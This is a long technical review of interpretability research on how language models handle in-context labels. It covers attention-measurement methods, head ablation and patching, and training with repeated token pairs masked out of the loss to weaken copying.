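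Even then, adding a fixed vector cannot capture some relations. It cannot turn "possible" into "impossible" and also turn "impossible" back into "possible", unless the vector is zero. (Multiplying by −1 can, so this is consistent with the result for antonyms on Llama-7B.) Relations in which many inputs share a label are also a problem. Adding the same vector to Hinton and Curie can give exactly "Researcher" only if the two people have identical vectors. A model could get round this by first removing everything about them except their occupation, but that step would already solve most of the problem. Merullo and colleagues likewise found their mechanism only for one-to-one relations.

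The toy data are even less suitable for shifting a label. The label vectors are random, so the difference between labels 24 and 26 has no built-in relation to the difference between values 9 and 11. The model could learn a space in which the two differences agree, but it would still have to determine which attribute should supply the shift. So even if the model starts by copying a label's vector, it still needs the association that identifies the task.

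### Attention without a useful message

A head might also attend to a label without passing on useful information. The label could be an attention sink with a value vector close to zero, or later layers might cancel the head's output or leave it unused. If the head attended because of a false match, it would copy a wrong label that other parts of the model would have to counteract.

In the hand-built circuit, a useful head could easily look idle. In the example with two demonstrations, the second-layer head for attribute 5 attends to label 30 because that label lacks a mark for attribute 5. The head copies at most the label's group. If it had attended to the query's position instead, it would have promoted label 17, based on the query's value of 2. The missing mark affects the answer through the label's key, which determines where the head attends, and not through the content that the head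 copies.

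## What attention measurements can and cannot show

A useful head in the hand-built circuit could have the same attention weights as a head that copies the label or one that has found a false match. Zhao and Inoue's plot therefore fits all four possibilities, in which the label token passes on the label space, the task, its own vector, or nothing useful. Researchers have refined the raw weights in several ways and have also intervened on attention directly. Interventions better distinguish the four possibilities, but they can also mislead.

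### Measuring attention to labels

The simplest measure is the raw attention weight $\alpha_{t,i}$. A head's weights add up to one, so a label can gain weight just because some other position has lost it.

Minegishi and colleagues measured label attention by summing the attention weights over all label positions. Cho and colleagues compute the same sum for each head of a language model and call it the head's "induction magnitude". This measure works whether or not the correct label is in the prompt. However, it cannot distinguish a head that attends to one label from a head that attends to all of them equally, and a high value doesn't show that the head copies anything.

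Singh and colleagues measure the strength of an induction head by a difference instead:

$$d = \alpha_{t,\text{correct}} - \alpha_{t,\text{incorrect}}$$

In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", $d$ is the weight from the last token to "0" minus the weight from the last token to "1". Unlike the sum, it detects matching. But in the unseen-label setting, the prompt contains no correct label to attend to, so $d$ is undefined. Treating the missing weight as zero would not help, because heads that put no attention on any label would then score highest. The score that Wang and colleagues used to relate attention to predictions has a similar limitation. It compares the attention on each label word in the prompt with the model's choice among those words, so it cannot be applied to an answer that is not in the prompt.

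For the toy data, one could instead measure the attention to labels that fit one of the query's values minus the attention to labels that fit none. A large difference would be evidence of false matches.

### Following attention through several layers

By the second layer, a label position may contain information from its input, and a raw weight does not show how much of what the head reads came from there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways of tracing attention back to the original tokens. Both start by averaging the attention weights of each layer $\ell$ over its heads, which gives a matrix $W^{\ell}$, and mixing in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream:

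$$A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 W^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I$$

*Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices from the first layer upwards, so $\tilde A^{\ell} = A^{\ell}\tilde A^{\ell-1}$. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves along a connection. *Attention flow* treats each weight as the capacity of that connection and calculates the maximum flow between the final position and a given token.

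Suppose that in the first layer a label puts 90% of its attention on its input and 10% on itself, while the query attends only to itself. In the second layer the query puts 80% on the label and 20% on itself.

| Token | Raw attention in the second layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration's input | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Label | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Query | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The rollout value for the input is $0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.18$, the product of the two halved weights on the path through the label. The flow value is the smaller of these weights, 0.40. Flow is calculated for one token at a time, so its values need not add up to one. Both methods attribute some influence to the input, which raw attention does not. But they use only attention weights, so the results would be the same if the label position passed on only its own identity.

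Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to see how much the prediction depended on it, and compared this with each measure of attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, where 1 is perfect agreement. The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model trained to classify film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that none of these tests used a standard of importance independent of the model.

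Rollout and flow also need a correction for models like Zhao and Inoue's, in which attention runs only backwards. Abnar and Zuidema's model could attend in both directions. With backward-only attention, more positions can attend to early tokens than to later ones, so both methods exaggerate the importance of the first demonstrations.

### Why 20% of the attention can outweigh 80%

What a head writes also depends on the vectors that its attention weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the product:

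$$\lVert \alpha_{t,i}\, f(h_i) \rVert, \qquad f(h) = (hW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $b_V$ is a constant vector that some models add to every value. The next table uses invented numbers for a head that reads two positions in the Hinton prompt.

| Position | Attention | Length of $f(h_i)$ | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Picasso" | 0.20 | 12 | 2.4 |

"Nurse" gets four times as much attention as the other token but contributes a third as much. The other token contributes more whenever its vector is more than four times as long as the vector for "nurse".

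Such large differences are possible but unusual for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured all 144 heads of BERT, an older language model from Google, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, vector lengths varied by about 22% around their average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token that ends each paragraph received a great deal of attention, but the more a head attended to it, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Most of that attention therefore moved very little information, which explains an earlier finding that changing the attention to separators barely affected BERT's predictions.

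A long contribution can still have little influence on the answer. If the long contribution from "Picasso" is at right angles to the direction that separates "Researcher" from "Painter", it has no direct effect on the choice between them, while the short contribution from "Nurse" might decide it. Multiplying each contribution by $W_U$ gives its direct effect on each logit but leaves out its effects through later layers.

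### Multiplying attention by its gradient

The saliency score of Wang and colleagues does take later layers into account. For attention from position $t$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$I_\ell(t,i) = \left|\,\sum_h A^{h,\ell}_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{h,\ell}_{t,i}}\,\right|$$

where $A^{h,\ell}_{t,i}$ is the weight in head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error. The derivative measures how quickly the error grows as the weight increases. If we ignore the curvature, setting a weight $A$ to zero changes the error by about

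$$-A\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

so the score estimates how much removing the attention would matter.

Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.8 and a derivative of −0.5. The product is −0.4, so removing the connection would increase the error by about 0.4. Another has a weight of 0.2 and a derivative of 3, and removing it would reduce the error by about 0.6. The absolute value ranks the second connection higher, even though it does harm. If the two weights belonged to different heads but the same pair of positions, they would partly cancel, leaving a score of 0.2. (Wang and colleagues report that taking the absolute value before adding up the heads gave similar results.)

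The saliency score's missing sign is a serious problem when the correct label is absent from the prompt. If attention to "Nurse" only promotes "Nurse", it increases the error on "Researcher" and gets a high saliency score. A head that helped produce "Researcher" could get the same score, and keeping the sign would distinguish the two.

There is some evidence that gradients improve on raw attention weights. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words from a model's input until its decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone. However, this product estimates the effect of small changes, so it may be inaccurate for a large one, such as removing a weight of 0.8.

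### Label positions, sinks and averages

None of these measures shows what information a head reads at a label position. Gao and Gao found heads in Qwen3-4B that spread their attention evenly over the label tokens and collect the gate signal from them. Patching the values they read at the labels transferred 93–100% of this signal. These heads would score well on any count of attention to labels, but they carry information about repetition in the whole prompt.

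A head's attention to a label can change just because an attention sink takes a larger or smaller share. Suppose a head always gives one label three times the weight of another. If the sink takes 90% of the attention, the labels get 7.5% and 2.5%. If the sink takes 20%, they get 60% and 20%. The 60% looks like a strong match, although the head's preference between the labels hasn't changed.

A head that attends heavily to a sink may still write something to its output. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues inferred from the Michael Jordan prompt that induction heads contribute almost no information from the demonstrations when the correct label is absent. Their evidence was the attention pattern in one layer, which makes this likely but does not measure what the heads wrote. The sink's value vector can also affect the prediction.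 When Gao and Gao set the value vector at the first position to zero in the layers that read labels, the margin fell by 0.33 nats on prompts without a repeated label. Doing the same at the second position had almost no effect.

The Michael Jordan result and Zhao and Inoue's plot each come from a single prompt, which is a weak basis for a general claim. One randomly chosen prompt could show a pattern that occurs in only 5% of prompts. If a pattern appeared in all of 20 randomly chosen prompts, a frequency below about 86% would be implausible.

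An average over heads doesn't show how much attention differs between them. In a layer with eight heads, an average of 10% on a label could mean that every head puts 10% there, or that one head puts 80% there and the others put none.

### Is attention an explanation?

Since at least 2019, researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights agreed only modestly with gradient measures of which words mattered, with a correlation of 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. Jain and Wallace also showed that very different weights could produce the same output. In one negative review, a model attended strongly to "waste", but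 alternative weights that emphasised "was" left the prediction unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's results about correlation but object to their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace searched for these weights separately for each input, without changing the parts of the model that compute attention, so no trained model was known to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

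"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether a trained model's attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes in medical records, this network scored 0.75 with the original weights and 0.40 with equal weights, where 1 is perfect. Weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention scored only 0.50. But on a similar task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. In two news tasks, models with equal weights were nearly as accurate as models that had learned where to attend, so attention can explain little about the predictions there.

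*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments. Those experiments used recurrent networks, so their results may not apply to transformers, but the same methods could be used on Zhao and Inoue's larger model. Researchers could replace its final attention weights with equal ones to see whether accuracy stays at 0.6, or train it from several random starting points to see whether it always attends to a label. If models with equal accuracy attended to different positions, we could not tell from one plot how the task has to be solved.

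### Blocking attention

Blocking attention from one position to another tests whether the model depends on that connection. Wang and colleagues did this by setting the chosen weights to zero. Another method blocks the connection before the softmax, which then redistributes the attention. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on a label, 0.15 on the sink and 0.05 on a colon. Setting the label's weight to zero leaves the other two unchanged, so the head writes less overall. Blocking before the softmax increases them to 0.75 and 0.25, so any change in the answer could come from the head reading five times as much from the colon.

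Information from the label can also reach the final position indirectly, through the tokens in between, so blocking only the direct connection can miss part of the label's influence. Blocking every connection out of the label removes these indirect paths, but it may also prevent the model from processing later demonstrations properly.

The choice of outcome also matters. Wang and colleagues measured "label loyalty", which is how often the model gives the same answer as before the intervention, and "word loyalty", which is the overlap between its five most likely words before and after. Neither measures accuracy. When Cho, Kato and colleagues cut the connections from labels to the query on unseen-label prompts, accuracy rose. Loyalty scores would have shown that the output changed, but not that it improved.

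### Removing heads

Ablation has shown that a head can matter for unseen labels without attending to them. Cho and colleagues looked for *denoising heads*, which they define as heads whose removal lowers the task-relevant share of the variation in the vectors at the final position. The table gives accuracy on unseen-label prompts with eight demonstrations, averaged over six datasets.

| Model | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without as many random heads |
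|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |

These heads were rarely the ones that attended most to labels. One plotted head attended almost entirely to the attention sink and the query's own words, so a search based on label attention would have missed it.

The label tokens may still have mattered. An earlier head may have moved information from them to the final position, where it could affect which of the query's words the denoising head attends to. Cho and colleagues similarly suggest that the head's query vector draws a representation of the task from the final position.

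A component can be important even if removing it has no effect. Singh and colleagues saw weaker induction heads make up for the loss of the strongest one. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and no removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing 24 of these heads together raised it by 1.90 nats. Removing heads in groups, or removing all but one, can reveal effects that single ablations miss.

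Removing a head also affects every later head that uses its output. To separate these indirect effects from the direct effect on the model's prediction, Singh and colleagues ablated the first layer's heads while keeping the second layer's attention weights and values as they were before the ablation. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first layer contributed almost entirely through its effect on the second.

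Finally, an ablation can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Gao and Gao tested whether a set of 67 heads was enough to produce the answer by replacing the outputs of the roughly one thousand other heads with averages from ordinary text. For one kind of label, the margin fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats, and it fell to almost the same value when they kept 67 random heads or none. The replacement disrupted the model too badly to compare the sets. They could compare them when they used averages from prompts with the same pair of labels. Cho and colleagues set head outputs to zero, which carries the same risk, although their random ablations did much less damage.

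### Patching keys and values

Patching keys and values separately, as Gao and Gao did, distinguishes where a head attends from what it copies. The layers to patch need as much care as the choice of keys or values. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one has "foo" wherever the other has "bar", and the reverse. Patching the keys and values at the label positions from the second prompt into the first, in every layer, always produces the second prompt's answer:

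1. Before the first layer, every other position has the same vector in both prompts.
2. Suppose these positions enter some layer with the vectors they have in the second prompt. They then compute the same queries, keys and values as in that prompt, and the patch supplies the matching keys and values at the labels. So the attention outputs are the same too. The feedforward block treats each position separately, so its outputs are also the same.
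3. These positions therefore enter the next layer with the second prompt's vectors, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

The final position is one of them, so the model must give the second prompt's answer. This result doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also holds for a transformer with random weights. Gao and Gao use it only to check that their code works. To learn something about a model, a researcher has to patch only some layers, only some heads, or only the keys or values.

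A restricted patch misses information that left the label positions in earlier layers, and it can combine keys and values that the model would never produce together. It also transfers only information that differs between the two prompts. If both prompts have countries as labels, patching between them can't show whether the label positions carry the information that the answer should be a country.

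### Tests for an absent label

In the prompt "Marie Curie: France, Pablo Picasso: France, Geoffrey Hinton:", the task is to name the country where each person made their career, so the correct label is "Canada", which does not appear in the prompt. If Louise Bourgeois and Edgard Varèse, who were born in Paris but made their careers in New York, replace Curie and Picasso, the only label shown is still "France". But the task is now to name the country of birth, so the correct label is "Britain", which is also absent from the prompt.

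Two quantities separate the label space from the task. One is the total probability $C$ that the model gives to names of countries. The other is its preference between the two answers:

$$M = \log P(\text{Canada}) - \log P(\text{Britain})$$

The table shows the result each possibility predicts. Each test starts from the prompt with Curie and Picasso and a model that answers it correctly. The last test patches values only in the layers where the query reads the labels. Because the labels are the same in both prompts, this patch can transfer only the information about the demonstrations that the model has stored with the labels.

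The predictions cover only information that reaches the query from label tokens. Editing the text may also change the information that reaches the query from other tokens, so both edits are worth repeating with attention to the labels blocked.

| What the labels pass on | Block the query's attention to the labels | Change both labels to "Brazil" | Change the people and keep the labels | Patch only the labels' values from the second prompt |
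|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label space | $C$ falls and $M$ stays the same | Little change | $M$ stays the same | No change |
| The task | $M$ falls towards its value without demonstrations | $M$ falls, because "Brazil" fits neither task | $M$ becomes negative | $M$ becomes negative if the values carry the task, but not if it acts through the keys |
| The label's own vector | "Canada" loses support | The answer moves to another country | $M$ changes only if something else alters the shift | No change |
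| Nothing useful | No loss, and "Canada" may gain if the head was copying "France" | No change, except that a head may copy "Brazil" instead of "France" | $M$ stays the same | No change |

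## Models trained with less pressure to copy

Tests on a finished model cannot show whether it had to learn copying before it could produce labels that the prompt lacks, because copying could help the model learn this and later go unused. In Minegishi and colleagues' experiments, the copying circuit and the circuit for several tasks shared a first layer, so learning one might make learning the other easier. To test whether language models need to learn copying first, Şahin and colleagues removed much of the reward for copying during training.

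### Heads that begin as induction heads

The best evidence for a stepping stone comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, it compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose combined output can make a model perform a task without demonstrations. To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They classified the top 2% of heads on the induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% on the function-vector score as function-vector heads.

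In seven of the models no head belonged to both groups, but the two scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, so an experiment that removes many induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from random ablations. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. The two groups mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

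The small effect of removing induction heads is an average, and it could hide large effects in opposite directions. An induction head should help when the correct label is in the prompt and may do harm when it is absent. The 19 evaluation tasks do not separate these cases. (Yin and Steinhardt write that the target output is "not part of the model's prompt", but they probably mean only that the model has to supply it, since some of their tasks ask for a word from the query.)

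Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. Those scores fell as the heads' function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

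One of their two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they work better. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The other conjecture is that the heads that seem to change actually perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall because they start attending to other things as well. But function-vector heads with little induction behaviour are important too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these heads are useful because they combine the two functions.

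The order in which heads appear does not show that the early ones are necessary for the later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only whether the model needs it at that stage. The head may have been needed earlier in training even if the finished model works without it. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

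### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin and colleagues changed what training rewards instead of removing heads. Their method is called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss (the error that training reduces) if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the current stretch of text, which is up to 2,048 tokens long. The set of masked positions is

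$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In "plum nine oak four plum nine", the pair "plum nine" occurs twice, so the second "nine" is masked and does not count toward the training loss. The second "plum" does count, because nothing before it predicts its return. The model still receives masked tokens as input and can use them to predict later ones.

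The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same random starting weights, one with the ordinary loss and one with masking. They trained both on 41.7 billion tokens, of which masking removed 13.2 billion (31.7%) from the loss.

A stricter version also masks near-repetitions. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their vectors are so similar that predicting one after the other has appeared could still teach a model to copy. This version treats two tokens as the same if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.3, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. It masks 52.5% of tokens, including many that have little to do with copying.

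Masking gives the model less practice in repeating earlier pairs and also teaches it to avoid repeating them. It excludes from the loss the tokens that repeating an earlier pair would predict correctly, and keeps those it would predict wrongly. In "plum nine oak four plum six", for example, "six" counts towards the loss, so an induction head that predicts "nine" increases the loss. On every token that counts, the model therefore does better if it gives a low probability to whatever followed the current token before.

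The effect on copying was large. In one test, each model read 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and had to predict the 25th. The masked model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter model's was 89% lower. On repeated passages from Wikipedia, the masked model's accuracy fell as training went on. It also did badly on extractive tasks. When asked for the first of three listed words, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

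### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each, such as naming capitals, forming past tenses and translating single words. In the standard evaluation, they drew demonstrations at random, so the correct label could appear among them. The target-excluded evaluation used the unseen-label setting.

With demonstrations drawn at random, the masked model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two models differed significantly. With the correct label excluded, it did better on 26 of 28. The stricter model did better than the ordinary one on 16 of 26, but its average was lower (12.8% against 15.1%) because it did much worse on some tasks and most of its gains were small.

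Each cell below gives accuracy in the standard evaluation, followed by accuracy without the correct label.

| Task | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Person to occupation | 18.5% / 0.4% | 4.4% / 2.6% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% / 2.7% | 17.4% / 36.8% |
| Person to sport | 23.3% / 10.1% | 28.6% / 42.8% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% / 30.7% | 42.3% / 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% / 55.3% | 78.2% / 78.2% |
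| Average of all 34 tasks | 20.6% / 15.1% | 19.5% / 22.1% |

The first row covers the task in the Hinton prompt. The ordinary model correctly named almost one occupation in five when the right one could appear among the demonstrations, and almost none when it could not. So nearly all of its apparent success depended on labels in the prompt. For capitals and past tenses, where two inputs rarely share a label, excluding the correct label changed almost nothing.

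On their project page, Şahin and colleagues report an average gap between the two evaluations of 4.7 percentage points for the ordinary model and 0.8 for the masked one. (These seem to be averages over training, since the gaps at the end were 5.5 and 2.6.) They interpret the ordinary model's gap as evidence that part of its standard accuracy comes from copying labels. This is reasonable, and it means that ordinary few-shot scores overstate how well such a model can answer without copying. However, the gap does not measure copying exactly, because excluding the correct label also hides part of the label space.

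The gap of 0.8 points is an absolute value, so it does not show which evaluation gave the higher score. At the end of training, the masked model did better without the correct label. This is consistent with a model that has learned to avoid repetition, but would be odd if the demonstrations only told the model what the task is. In the sentiment task, five demonstrations will include the correct label about 97% of the time if the two labels are equally common. The masked model tends to avoid that label, and scored 17.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When every demonstration has the wrong label, avoiding repetition favors the correct one. A larger version of the masked model, with 2.8 billion parameters, rose from 28.8% to 86.7% on this task when the correct label was missing.

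The masked model's lead in the target-excluded evaluation is therefore partly due to the test itself. Minegishi and colleagues' small transformers learned the same behavior from prompts that never contained the correct label, whereas the masked model seems to have learned it from ordinary text with a masked loss.

Avoiding labels from the prompt cannot explain all of the masked model's success. A model that only avoided "Athens" and "Beijing" would still have to find "Cairo" among all the other words in its vocabulary, and the masked model gave the right capital for 42% of countries. It also did better than the ordinary model on the tasks where exclusion made no difference, with every significant comparison in its favor for translation, plurals, past tenses, synonyms and antonyms. Some of this lead may come from the ordinary model answering with labels from other demonstrations, and counting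 those errors would test this. The masked model also probably benefits because its updates all come from tokens that repetition doesn't predict, which gives it relatively more practice at producing words it can't copy. The results are good evidence that a model can learn abstractive tasks with much less copying, and weaker evidence that copying holds models back.

### When the ability appears

The order of events in training also counts against the idea that models must form induction heads before they can predict absent labels. Two more pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, trained from different random starting weights, stayed below 3% in the target-excluded evaluation until about step 3,000. After that, the ordinary and masked models improved together, although only the ordinary models had gone through the usual burst of induction-head formation. If predicting absent labels depended on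 that burst, the masked models should have fallen behind.

The early jump in Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning mainly reflects how much repetition ordinary text contains. The measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It made its usual early jump in the ordinary models, but in the masked models it stayed near zero and then turned negative, which could be mistaken for a failure of in-context learning. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only from tokens that no repeated pair predicts, the 1-billion-parameter models no longer differed significantly, and both improved gradually. Yin and Steinhardt had found a similar split in fully trained models. In most of them, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy.

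Function-vector heads still developed in the masked model and mattered for abstractive tasks. This is evidence against the strong form of Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture, that a model needs fully developed induction heads before it can have function-vector heads. A weaker form is still possible, because the masked model developed some heads that attend as induction heads do.

### Matching without copying

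In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads put more than 80% of their attention, at some point in training, on the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Only one head in the masked model did, but its ten strongest matching heads still put an average of 40% of their attention on that token, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's top ten. Şahin and colleagues replaced each head's output at the final position with that head's average output and measured the probability of the token the head should have copied. The probability rose for six of the masked model's ten heads, so these heads had been suppressing the token they attended to. The ordinary model's top ten included two such heads.

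It makes sense for a head to learn this, because the earlier continuation is wrong on every token that counts toward the loss, and a head that finds it can reduce the error by lowering its probability. In the Hinton prompt, such a head could attend to "Nurse" and make it less likely, though like the brakes in Qwen, it would not identify the right answer.

Part of the attention pattern may develop without being rewarded in training. The researchers took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from the partly trained ordinary model and fed it into an untrained model. The highest matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest matching heads at the end of training. The scores are small, but they suggest that random weights already incline some heads towards matching once an earlier layer records the preceding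 token. Such a record is also useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a word.

In an earlier attempt at the same project, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for the induction-head attention pattern to the loss. The pattern weakened, but the model could still repeat random sequences, because its heads had learned to attend to a neighbouring position and read the token from there.

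Ordinary training also produces heads that oppose the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on number puzzles with the labels "A" and "B". (This is not the Wang who led the study of label words.) Some task-sensitive heads supported the correct label and others opposed it, and removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, the head that opposed the correct label most strongly got almost all of its negative effect from the demonstrations' labels. When Wang kept that head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among positions, 82% of the effect disappeared in one set of puzzles and 52% in the other.

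These models' accuracies on the puzzles were not far above chance (50%), and both labels could appear in the prompt. A head's role also depended on the task, since the group that opposed correct answers in one set of puzzles supported them for antonyms. But the results show the kind of cancellation that could complicate Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. In the smallest model, removing the supporting heads lowered the margin between the labels by 0.25 nats, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged.

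### Copying that masking does not reach

The masked model could still repeat some random sequences, and its concept induction heads, which carry the meanings of whole words, scored about as high as the ordinary model's. Masking repeated pairs does not discourage a model from moving the meaning of "Nurse", or the information that the answer should be an occupation, to the query. So Hapax mainly tests whether abstractive tasks depend on literal copying. Such training might not weaken generalized induction as Zhao and Inoue describe it.

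The result also held for the larger pair of models, which makes it less likely to depend on scale. Without the correct label, the masked model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 30.3% and the ordinary one 18.4%, and the masked model scored higher in all 29 significant comparisons. Both sizes are small by current standards, though, and the runs were short. Training of the 1-billion-parameter models stopped after 19,900 steps, not long after the point at which Yin and Steinhardt saw function-vector heads emerge in a run of 143,000. At both sizes, with or without masking, the models scored below 3% on naming an occupation that was missing from the demonstrations, so none of them could do the task that motivated the term.

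Şahin and colleagues came closest to testing what label tokens contribute when they removed previous-token heads, which can attach a record of the input to its label. Removing two of these heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the masked models lost less. The researchers interpret this as a sign that masking leads to strategies spread over more of the network. However, previous-token heads work throughout the prompt and also help to assemble words, so the drop in accuracy may not come from the labels. Blocking attention from the query to the label tokens would be a more direct test. The masked model names the right country for 39% of landmarks when no demonstration has that country as its label, so there are many correct answers to test this way.
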